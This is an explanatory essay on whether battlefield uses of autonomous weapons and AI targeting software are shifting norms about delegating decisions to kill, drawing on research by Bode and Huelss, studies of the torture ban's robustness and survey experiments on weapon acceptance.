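# Whether battlefield precedents shift norms on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI

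## What it means to delegate a decision to kill, and how a norm can be seen to move

Delegating a decision to kill means giving a machine a step in that decision that a person used to take. Armed forces have done this for decades. The political scientist Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces the practice to the air defence systems of the 1960s, whose designers automated them because human crews reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states operate some type of air defence system. More recently, armed forces have also used drones that find and follow a target on their own, and software that searches surveillance data and proposes targets for officers to approve. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, but still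 have no binding agreement on them.

People disagree about whether the use of AI in battle is changing what armed forces, governments and the public regard as acceptable. A precedent is an earlier use that others can point to, copy or treat as normal. A norm is a shared standard of what is appropriate, whether or not it is law. Two people can agree on every fact of a strike and still disagree about which decision the machine made, or about what would count as a change in a norm.

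### The steps of an attack

Military planners call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain, and machines took it over piece by piece. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists some of the functions they took on, including tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition at the end of its flight. The US military later fielded weapons that operated autonomously across the whole sequence. Six steps are enough to compare systems: detect an object, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, strike, and stop.

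Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles that have got past their other defences. The Navy tested it aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, and production began a year later. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire, work that usually takes several separate systems. The list includes no approval step. In automatic mode, the crew has approved the attack in advance by switching the mode on, before there is a particular missile to attack.

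A target-proposing program works at the start of the chain that leads to a strike. It finds patterns in large bodies of data and suggests targets or courses of action. A person then approves or rejects the suggestion, and somebody else carries out the strike with a separate weapon. The best-known American case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. Bode counts it among the three most reported cases of AI in military decision-making, along with the programs used in Ukraine and in Gaza.

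| Step | Phalanx in automatic mode | A target-proposing program |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The gun's radar searches the sky | Software searches images and other data |
| Identify | The gun's computer evaluates the threat | Software labels the object or person |
| Select | The computer picks and tracks a target | Software suggests or ranks; a person chooses |
| Approve | The crew approves in advance, by switching the mode on | A person approves each target |
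| Strike | The gun fires | A separate crew or weapon attacks |
| Stop | The gun ceases fire; the crew can also switch it off | People call off the attack |

The number of steps a machine performs is a poor guide to how much of the moral decision people have delegated to it. The gun performs far more of the steps on its own than the program does, yet it troubles most people much less, since it mainly shoots at missiles close to the ship it protects (though it can also engage aircraft, which may have people in them). The program never fires anything, but it can put a named person on a list.

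The boundaries between steps are also less clear than they look in a table. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to "select and engage" targets. Heather Roff, who researches the ethics of such weapons, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *problem defining autonomous weapons* whether "select" there means anything more than "detect". If it does not, a great many existing weapons qualify as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, so a person has plainly selected the target. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm would have to search for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation. If it does, the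 drones take over selection from the commander after launch, although nobody decided that they should. Tan points out that current US policy does not specify how narrowly a commander must define the group of targets.

### Where the person stands

The human role in an attack is usually described in relation to a decision loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can stop an attack that would otherwise proceed, and a person out of the loop cannot act in time, or at all. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) classes remotely piloted drones as having a human in the loop, and describes an expected shift towards the other two arrangements as weapons become more autonomous. When Phalanx is in automatic mode, its crew is on the loop if there is time to intervene, and out of it if a missile is a few seconds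 away.

An autonomous weapon, then, is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition describes a way of using a weapon better than it describes the weapon itself. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, complains that many existing systems meet several of the Pentagon's definitions at once, depending on the mode in which they run. Its example is C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Because a change of setting can move the same machine from one category to another, a count of autonomous weapons in the world's arsenals would not show how often anyone uses them autonomously.

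Three positions are also too few to describe human control. The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale of five levels, and Bode and Huelss pick out several points along it. At the top, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Lower down, a person chooses from a list that a program has drawn up. Lower still, the program selects the target and the person has a limited time to veto. The first two both count as "in the loop", though the person with the list may know nothing about the targets beyond what the program supplies.

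A program that draws up such a list is a decision support system, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves formal approval to a person. Its typical weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that supervisors of existing systems sometimes have as little as ten seconds to say yes or no, which is hardly enough to verify a target independently. It is therefore useful to reserve the term human control for a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force, since a human in the loop may have a good deal of that ability or almost none.

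Governments have not settled how much human judgment they require. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Tan, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That reasoning has some merit, since a sailor facing a missile and an officer reviewing a list of names do not need the same safeguards. But the vagueness also lets a government reduce the human role considerably without announcing a change of policy.

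### Four ways to see a norm move

Political scientists mostly define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, following Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A habit becomes a norm only when people consider it appropriate, meaning they think that one ought to follow it, or at least that nobody has grounds to object. Norms in this sense need not be good ones, since slavery, for example, rested on a norm while enough people thought it proper.

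Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they look at how others react when a state breaks or follows it. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, while following it brings praise or, when the norm is very strong, no reaction. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States kept using the mines and explaining why it had to, which was evidence that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain. Because a state can recognise a norm while violating it, Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's strength separately from behaviour.

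For delegation to machines there are four things to measure, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

Conduct, meaning what forces do, is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is mostly secret and often comes from interested parties. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, answered that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Bode notes that STM had earlier advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". There is still dispute over which mode it was in that day in Libya, and therefore over whether it attacked without human supervision.

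Declared policy is what governments say they do, allow or want, in directives, speeches and votes. Law is what treaties, statutes and courts require. Attitudes are what voters, soldiers or officials say they accept when asked, and these groups may disagree. A shift in any of the four is evidence about a norm, but none of them is the norm itself.

They can also move in opposite directions, as they did in 2026. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In September the defence secretary created a new command because the Pentagon's purchasing system was not keeping pace with the technology, according to Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). So proposed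 US law moved towards restraint while US policy moved towards more autonomy. In November the 128 parties to the CCW agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, after some had objected to the word "negotiate". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept binding rules. Campaigners at the same meeting said that armies were already deploying the technology. Someone could cite the command as evidence that the norm was collapsing, or the bill as evidence that it was holding, but neither shows what the public thought.

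### The standard account of how norms arise

In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, a norm's life cycle has three stages. First, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that something familiar is wrong or something unfamiliar is right. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this for the protection of the wounded after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. If the advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which other governments follow out of pressure to conform, a wish to look legitimate and concern for their own esteem. In the third stage, the norm becomes a habit and people stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. From cases like this, Finnemore and Sikkink infer that tipping rarely happens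 before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that it matters which states they are, since some can defeat the norm's purpose by staying out. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict when it would.

Autonomous weapons fit the early part of this story quite well. There are advocates, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters at the November 2026 conference. That is about half the members of the UN and well past a third. But no cascade has followed among the critical states, which are the ones that build the weapons. Supporting a future treaty is also easier for a government than giving up a weapon it owns, so the 98 may overstate how many have adopted the norm.

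### The problem of proof

Suppose delegation is more widely accepted after a war than before it. The war may not be the cause, because over the same years image recognition improved, chips became cheaper, and people got used to AI at work and on their phones. Any of these could have raised acceptance of military AI without the war. A factor like this, which moves two things together while neither influences the other, is called a common cause. It is the most obvious rival explanation for any claim that acceptance in war spreads to civilian life, because police forces and hospitals draw on the same advances in technology as armies do. Acceptance can also come first, since a government that already finds delegation acceptable will be quicker to use it in a war.

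A fair test would need a measure before the war, the same measure afterwards, and a group that the war did not reach. The arithmetic is simple. Take invented figures: in a country at war, acceptance of weapons that fire without individual approval rises from 30 to 45 per cent, and in a similar country that stayed out of it, acceptance rises from 30 to 40 per cent over the same period. The estimated effect of the war is then

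(45 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

Ten of the fifteen points would have come anyway. The subtraction works only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the war, which nobody can observe directly. At best, researchers can check whether the two were changing at the same rate before the war.

Real cases fall short of this. There is hardly an unexposed group, because footage of drone strikes reaches everyone with a phone, and if the comparison country has absorbed some of the effect, subtracting its change will understate the war's influence. Baselines are a worse problem. Navies had been running automatic guns for more than forty years before the war in Ukraine, so a survey from the eve of that war would already include whatever effect those guns had on the norm. There may be no clean series at all for conduct. Ruigrok describes how Bode's team works around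 military secrecy by reading manufacturers' brochures, comparing civilian versions of the same technology and talking to officials off the record. These methods can show how a practice developed, but they cannot easily show what would have developed without the battlefield precedent.

If officials cite an earlier use to justify a new one, or write it into a manual or a purchasing requirement, that is weaker but still useful evidence that the precedent had influence. A common cause behind both uses would not by itself produce those references. The evidence is stronger when the places most exposed to the precedent change first and most.

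### Three views

There are three competing views of how battlefield use affects norms. The first, developed by Bode and Huelss, is that repeated use sets the standard, so a practice-based norm forms in design offices and operations rooms before anyone debates it. The second is that a norm can keep its force even while states break it, which scholars call norm robustness. The third is that most people have no fixed principle about delegating decisions to kill and accept it conditionally, depending on the results, the threat they face and the safeguards in place.

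All three are consistent with armies delegating more each year. They differ on what happens after an automated system kills the wrong people, including whether armed forces take back the steps they had delegated. They also differ on whether practice can weaken a ban that a government has stated openly, and whether a permission granted out of wartime need ends when the need does. Another difference is whether an approval given in ten seconds preserves the old standard or replaces it without acknowledgment. They also imply different answers about whether a police department or a hospital will treat what an army has done as a reason to do something similar.

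## The view that repeated use sets the standard

In the standard account in political science, norms come out of public argument. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss accept that this happens, but think the account leaves out the years when armed forces already use a weapon and nobody is debating it. Governments agreed comprehensive rules on chemical and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them, and researchers have mostly studied the debates that followed, paying much less attention to how the users had first worked out a proper way of using such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) look at submarines, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Of these, governments banned only the lasers before they were fully operational.

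Bode and Huelss also criticise scholars for studying mostly fundamental norms, such as human rights or the taboo on nuclear weapons, which concern what is morally right. They add procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation. In an army these include efficiency, obedience to orders and defeating the enemy. Other scholars had noticed such standards but ranked them low. The political scientist Antje Wiener, for example, put fundamental norms at the top of a scale and standardised procedures, which people dispute least on ethical grounds, at the bottom.

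Bode and Huelss draw the opposite conclusion from the same scale. If nobody disputes procedures on ethical grounds, they can change a great deal before anyone objects. A fundamental norm also has to be applied through some procedure. For example, a duty to keep people in control of weapons has little content until somebody decides how many seconds the operator has to make a decision.

A useful weapon can also come to be seen as legitimate. An army wants to keep its soldiers alive because it fights better that way, and the public at home thinks protecting them is right. A weapon that removes soldiers from danger meets both standards, so an argument about efficiency becomes one about legitimacy.

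### From a design decision to a norm

Air defence is this school's most developed case. The process begins with designers who want speed. Bode gives the example of the Crotale, a French system whose designers automated every decision in detecting and tracking a target to shorten its reaction time. The operator keeps a brief opportunity to override the software's choice of sensor. Bode and Huelss explain that the pressure to automate is general because a machine that needs a person's approval to attack must send its data and wait for an answer, and an enemy may interfere with the link in the meantime. Designers can act on these performance concerns without ever deciding that human judgment matters less.

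In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) describe how operators move from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have little to do for long stretches, then have only seconds to judge the output of a system they may not fully understand.

The reduced human role becomes routine with repetition. Crews train for it, manufacturers design for it, and more states buy the equipment. According to Bode and Watts, specialists in human-machine interaction considered the result deeply problematic, and their criticism led to some tactical changes in how crews operate but not to a more fundamental reassessment of whether to keep automating. Bode emphasises that nobody intended the resulting norm, which developed over decades through separate decisions by various states.

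*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode 2023) distinguishes norms that arise from open argument, such as the talks in Geneva, from norms that arise from designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them, mostly out of public view. It also distinguishes normality, which comes from repetition, from normativity, the sense that a thing is proper. The view that repeated use sets the standard depends on normality turning into normativity.

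Bode found that when the practice came up in Geneva, some delegations ignored it, some distanced themselves from it by arguing that existing weapons have human operators and so are irrelevant to the subject, and others praised it. CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, an official project report in the EU's database of research results, records that this last group presented existing systems as "best practices". None of these responses involves examining how much control the operators really have. The parties broadly agree that people must retain control over force but not on what that requires, so a weapon that has been in service for forty years with a person at the console offers a ready-made answer.

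Silence is harder to interpret than praise, which shows approval. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) discusses states that have said nothing about targeted killing. Some legal scholars treat such silence as tacit support and others deny that it proves any change in the law, while Bode concludes only that it adds to the uncertainty. The same caution should apply to air defence. A delegation may say nothing because it approves, because it has not considered the matter, or because it does not want to discuss its own weapons. Silence can still validate a practice in a limited way, because the practice continues while the rules are being written, and a government that objects later will have to explain why it did not object before.

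### Why the result is not customary law

Repeated use alone does not create customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states. Lawyers recognise such a rule when they find both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or allows the practice. In 2018 Bode and Huelss found neither in the use of armed drones. They thought a customary rule on autonomous weapons was even further off, because very few states were developing the most advanced ones.

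Air defence differs in that dozens of states operate it, but the legal belief is still missing. Operating routines are largely hidden, and a crew that leaves a gun in automatic mode has not expressed an opinion about the law. There may also be no written rule for the practice to change. Bode points out that no provision of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, requires weapons to stay under human control. The late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, said this was because people had always made the decision to use force, so nobody had needed to spell the assumption out.

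Bode sees two ways this could develop. Practice may gradually change how governments understand core provisions of the law, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Or the law may stay the same on paper but lose importance as armed forces work to a lower standard. A researcher who looked only at treaties and court rulings would miss the second kind of change.

### What the AutoNorms project can and cannot show

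Since August 2020, Bode has led AutoNorms, the main attempt to document this process, with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. The evidence on air defence consists of a catalogue, compiled from open sources, of the automated features of 28 systems, and a close study of four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. A second catalogue covers loitering munitions, armed drones that can circle over an area before they strike. Members of the team also sit in on UN meetings. Ruigrok lists China, Japan, Russia and the United States as the countries under study, and CORDIS adds France and India. However, the findings CORDIS reports up to January 2025 concern only China, Russia and the United States.

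A catalogue of technical features is good evidence of what designers automated but poor evidence of what crews do, because the sources seldom reveal which mode was on. Brochures are also biased. Bode and Huelss themselves quote the observation that defence companies emphasise the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down when the UN takes an interest. The team cannot correct for this by watching military exercises, especially in Russia and China.

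Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses, which need different evidence. The first is that an operator cannot exercise real judgment at a given moment, which a good accident report can establish. The second is that control has become less meaningful over the decades. To show this, one would want comparable records of how crews worked in, say, 1980, 2000 and 2020, but most of those records are secret.

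This view is weakest where it links military practice to diplomats' positions. Diplomats may accept a limited form of human control because decades of practice have made it seem proper, or because they want to protect weapons their governments own. Either motive would produce the same three responses in Geneva. It would help to look at governments that own no such systems. If they also regard the operator's role as adequate, self-interest is a less likely explanation.

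AutoNorms researchers traced Russia's position in Geneva to a pursuit of status, and the American position partly to stories about AI in popular culture. They found that China's position ambiguously reflects the views of various groups in Chinese society. The project's broad definition of practice covers all of these influences, either as practices or as their products, but none of them is the experience of running an air defence system. AutoNorms has shown quite convincingly that low levels of human control preceded the debate and that diplomats have mostly left them alone, but not how much of the diplomats' attitude the practice caused.

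### A naval officer's objections

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy reviewed the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* for Air University Press. He considers its idea of procedural norms a novel contribution, but thinks the chapter on air defence fails to support it.

Highley objects that the book relies on five failures, most of them in the confusion of combat, and ignores "the much more numerous successes". He judges that human error was a root cause of all five, so their connection with autonomy is weak and they may even favour more automation. He also disputes that these systems are autonomous in any strong sense. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system, fights in automatic mode exactly as people have prescribed, the crew can revoke that mode at any time, and people can query the system afterwards to find out why it acted as it did.

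The other main objection, from Highley, is that lawyers, governments and the public had years to expose any gradual loss of human control and did not. He thinks Bode and Huelss exaggerate when they write that nobody has questioned the integration of autonomous features. He also thinks they treat procedural norms as less legitimate than publicly debated ones without demonstrating the danger.

Bode and Huelss have a good reply to the claim that human error explains such disasters. They argue that the disasters typically arise from the way people and machines work together, and they borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for behaviour that he or she could barely control. Calling an operator's mistake the root cause therefore does not exonerate a design that made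 the mistake likely. But the term could be stretched to excuse any operator, so applying it requires showing how the design contributed in each case.

Highley's complaint about selection is right if the question is how often these systems go wrong, because five failures cannot establish a rate without a count of the engagements that went well. But the theory is about what role armed forces accept for people, and a success can show that this role is small as clearly as a failure can. If a gun destroys a real missile before its operator has understood what was happening, the engagement has succeeded with little human control. Failures are also better documented. Bode told Ruigrok that such crises often prompted greater openness, with more people speaking up and more reports on how the systems had operated. Records from routine operations would settle the point, but neither side has produced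 them.

The point about Aegis is sound but limited. An unambiguous explanation after the event helps investigators but comes too late for the operator. The crew can revoke automatic mode, as with Phalanx, but how much that helps depends on how much time they have left.

Highley takes the decades without a public challenge to suggest that there was little to expose. Bode and Huelss see them as what a practice-based norm would look like, since almost nobody outside the armed forces could see it forming. The silence fits both accounts equally well, so it does not help choose between them. The specialists' criticism is more informative. It shows that Bode and Huelss overstated the case when they wrote that nobody had questioned the practice. It also shows that armed forces heard the objection, adjusted some procedures and kept the reduced human role, which is better evidence of acceptance than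 silence would have been.

Highley has the better argument on the wording and on the missing successes. "Meaningless" is too strong a word for air defence in general, though Bode and Watts mostly confine it to some situations. The narrower claim, that many states have come to treat a small human role as good enough, still stands after the review. It is plausible but unproven that this acceptance then shapes the rules for newer weapons.

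### What would count against the view

This kind of theory can easily become impossible to refute. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that armed forces are organised around control and often dislike handing it over, and that the US military cancelled several autonomous programmes after considerable investment. They describe this reluctance as procedural norms working against autonomy. But if a fielded weapon is evidence of one procedural norm and a cancelled weapon is evidence of another, no outcome could count against the theory unless it predicts a direction. Bode and Huelss do predict one. They expect that once one military gains an advantage from autonomy, others will come under pressure to follow, and that practice will set the standard whether or not governments agree on a ban.

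If this view is right, new weapons will likely give humans the same small role as the systems they replace, even for tasks that leave time for a larger one. After a fatal error, armed forces will likely repair the software or the training without changing how tasks are divided between humans and machines. When governments finally define adequate human control, they will likely describe what their existing weapons already provide. Permission first given in an emergency will likely become ordinary through use and outlast the emergency.

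Bode and Watts hold that an operator has meaningful control only if he or she understands how the system makes its targeting decisions, understands the situation, and can question what the system proposes. If armed forces made newer systems better than older ones on all three counts, without a treaty to force them, the trend would be evidence against the theory. The evidence would be stronger if a government adopted a standard that its own weapons failed to meet and then changed the weapons.

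Bode also worries about civilian life. In the interview with Ruigrok, she describes a slippery slope in which accepting less human control in war makes similar reductions seem normal in policing, welfare and employment. This prediction is riskier than her argument about armed forces, and it could be wrong even if that whole argument is right, since a police department may automate for reasons unrelated to war.

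## The views that the rule survives being broken, or that acceptance follows results

The best-known battlefield precedent of the twentieth century led to a prohibition. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. Many people expected armies to use such weapons again, but no state has done so in war. *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (Tannenwald, 2018) describes a taboo against using nuclear weapons first, which grew out of revulsion at their destructiveness and which leaders and publics around the world came to share. American leaders defended the bomb as a way of saving their own soldiers' lives, the kind of argument that Bode and Huelss think makes a weapon legitimate, but people still came to abhor the bomb.

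The atomic bombings of Japan show that using a weapon can turn people against it. They do not refute a theory about routines, because two bombs in three days are not a routine. They also cannot show whether a norm survives a violation, because the nuclear taboo formed afterward and nobody has broken it since. Tannenwald did think that President Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017 had put the taboo under pressure. Researchers have therefore studied norms that states did break, and many conclude that such norms hold up surprisingly well. Other scholars doubt that most people had a fixed norm about weapons to begin with.

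### Two kinds of dispute

*Things we lost in the fire*, a 2013 paper by the political scientists Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, separates disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. A government disputes application when it accepts the norm but denies that it covers the case at hand, or disagrees about what it requires there, as when an army defends a ten-second check as sufficient human control. It disputes validity when it denies that the norm should govern such cases at all, as when an army says machines should be free to choose whom to kill.

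Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes about a norm's application leave it standing, while disputes about its validity often weaken it over time. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, examined six cases, including the ban on torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the slave trade. They found that norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when only the application was disputed, provided the dispute did not become permanent. That condition matters for autonomous weapons because governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about what human control requires.

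Condemnation can strengthen a norm. When critics accuse a government of breaking it, a government that wants to stay respectable argues that its conduct was within the rules. When other governments, courts and experts reject that argument, they have to spell out what the norm requires. The norm may end up more precise, leaving the next violator with one fewer excuse. None of this happens if nobody learns of the violation or nobody objects.

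### What happened to the ban on torture

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government tortured suspected terrorists while denying that it did so. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) report in *Contestation from within* that the CIA held 119 people between 2002 and 2008 and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them. Justice Department lawyers defended the practice in memos that narrowed the definition of torture to pain on the level of organ failure or death, and argued that the president's powers as commander-in-chief exempted him from international law.

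The ban on torture allows no exceptions, even in an emergency, so anyone who claims one is rejecting part of the norm itself. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) calls the American position covert validity contestation, meaning an attack on the norm disguised as a dispute about how to apply it.

In 2006 an American delegation defended this position before the Committee against Torture, the experts who monitor the UN treaty against torture. The committee rejected it and told the United States to give up waterboarding and other methods. It repeated that the ban on torture applies in the fight against terrorism, and insisted that the purpose of inflicting pain counts as well as its severity. America's allies also criticised the programme, and few governments adopted its legal arguments. By 2008 the United States had practically stopped making those arguments.

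Lesch and colleagues partly credit the committee's procedure, which puts every member state through the same review. They contrast it with the International Criminal Court's pursuit of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. African governments first disputed how the norm applied, asking the UN Security Council to suspend the case, and got almost no response. Some then rejected the court altogether, and the African Union called on its members to leave, though by 2024 only Burundi had done so. A complaint about how a norm applies can therefore become an attack on the norm itself if nobody answers it.

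Schmidt and Sikkink measured the damage to the torture ban in four ways: whether states still believed in the norm, how they reacted to violations, whether they complied, and whether they built the norm into their laws and institutions. The ban did well on most of these measures. No state withdrew from any of the three torture treaties. After 2000, 26 countries formally objected when others attached reservations that undercut the UN treaty, which few had done before. Dutch worries that prisoners might end up in Guantanamo Bay delayed a deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. The average level of torture worldwide stayed about the same.

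The exception was among the forty states that took an active part in the American programme, for example by hosting a secret prison or helping with a kidnapping. Before 2001 their average torture scores did not differ significantly from those of other states, but afterwards their scores worsened by comparison. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that researchers would want for AI weapons, and it suggests that taking part in a violation can encourage further violations. The participation and the torture could also have a common cause, because a government facing an insurgency has reasons both to help the CIA and to torture its own prisoners. But some officials cited the American precedent directly. When a US official complained about detentions in The Gambia, the speaker of its National Assembly compared them to Guantanamo. Schmidt and Sikkink also found that the democracies among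 the forty did not get worse.

The ban on torture weakened more inside the United States. McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, argued that Americans had come to accept torture as a useful weapon, even though most of the world still thought the ban was right. Christopher Kutz's explanation, in *How Norms Die* (2014), is that limits on the use of force are most secure in the hands of professionals who are fairly insulated from politics and expect to act consistently over many years. In a democracy, a frightened public and politicians who appeal to the national interest can override these professionals. Kutz adds that a norm can also lie dormant and revive, as this one arguably did when President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in 2009.

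The torture ban held in law and in most governments' declarations, but weakened in the conduct of America's partners and in American attitudes. Whether it survived therefore depends on how one defines a norm's strength. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, observe that scholars have often reached competing conclusions because they use different concepts of strength.

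### Why human control may be harder to defend

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) make the boldest claim for robustness, arguing that a norm is part of a larger structure of rules and can withstand a great deal of non-compliance. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them.

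This argument is a useful corrective to the view that each violation ends a norm. But if a modified norm counts as having survived, Bode and Huelss could agree with almost all of it, because a norm that survives on paper may still lose its influence on practice. The remaining disagreement is whether critics could still use the norm to make a government explain itself and change course.

The torture ban had advantages that the norm of human control lacks. Several treaties ban torture, and one defines it in detail. Schmidt and Sikkink found that the expectation of enforcement greatly strengthened resistance, because European officials feared that their own courts would hold them responsible for helping the CIA. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds has less to fear, since no treaty specifies how long the check must take. Torture also left witnesses and, at Abu Ghraib prison in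 Iraq, photographs, whereas a crater doesn't show whether a person or a program selected the target.

Vagueness may help the norm last, though not in a way its supporters would want. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) found that precise norms are most at risk when circumstances change, while vague ones tend to survive. By that reasoning, a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" should last, because almost any practice can be made to fit it.

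### Acceptance that depends on results

Robustness scholars assume that people hold some standard about a practice before anyone breaks it. Sceptics argue that most people have never formed a view on which steps of an attack a machine may perform and, when asked, judge the weapon by whether it works, whether it protects their own side, and whether the enemy already has it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2016, after survey experiments in which Americans opposed them less if other countries were developing them.

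The history of weapons offers some support for the view that acceptance follows results. Many people in antiquity thought it cowardly to kill from a distance, but armies now do nearly all their killing that way. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reviews the research on modern cases. In an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Horowitz and Vipin Narang found that states seeking weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent lost interest in chemical and biological ones once they had the atomic bomb. Governments that seem to reject poison gas on moral grounds may sometimes just have a better weapon.

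Officers have a professional reason to think this way. Commanders are responsible for the mission and for their soldiers' lives, and would need a very good argument for refusing a weapon that protects both. Fear of the enemy adds to the pressure, because an army that insists on approving each shot may lose soldiers if the other side's drones can attack without waiting for a person.

Delegation also has a moral argument in its favor, because machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could follow the laws of war more reliably than a person can. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it can hold its fire until the target is certain because it does not have to put its own survival first. If Arkin is right, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and supporters of that requirement would have to explain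 why the principle justifies them.

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that human crews wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 1,000 strikes and a machine does so in 2. If the machine makes strikes so cheap and safe that the army carries out 3,000 instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 4 to 6. The machine's error rate is also hard to establish, because a machine that does well in trials may do worse against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. And unlike one frightened soldier's mistake, a software fault can repeat itself in every copy of the weapon.

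People who accept delegation because of its results still have norms. Someone who prefers the machine because it kills fewer civilians has a strong norm about protecting civilians and a weak one, or none, about who should make the decision. People who object on principle would object even to a perfect machine. The two groups disagree about whether a human decision has value apart from its results, and no record of accuracy could settle that.

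### How much the type of weapon matters

If acceptance depended only on results, people would not care which weapon achieved them. Allison and colleagues tested this in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the US military was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

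Each respondent judged twenty possible strikes in ten pairs. The researchers varied four features at random: the country attacked, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Respondents rated each strike from 1, strong disapproval, to 5, strong approval, and then picked one strike from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

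| Change in the strike | Average change in approval (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 instead of 65 per cent chance of success | +0.18 |
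| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

The effects are large for the weapons of mass destruction. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one with lower odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the pattern, since respondents thought a counterattack about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1 per cent) and a chemical one (87.6 per cent).

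Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most and the type of weapon comes second. Respondents said the same, with 71.4 per cent calling the number of deaths very important and 57.6 per cent calling the weapon very important. Yet on the approval scale, switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon reduced support more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount", so people may be less consequentialist than they believe.

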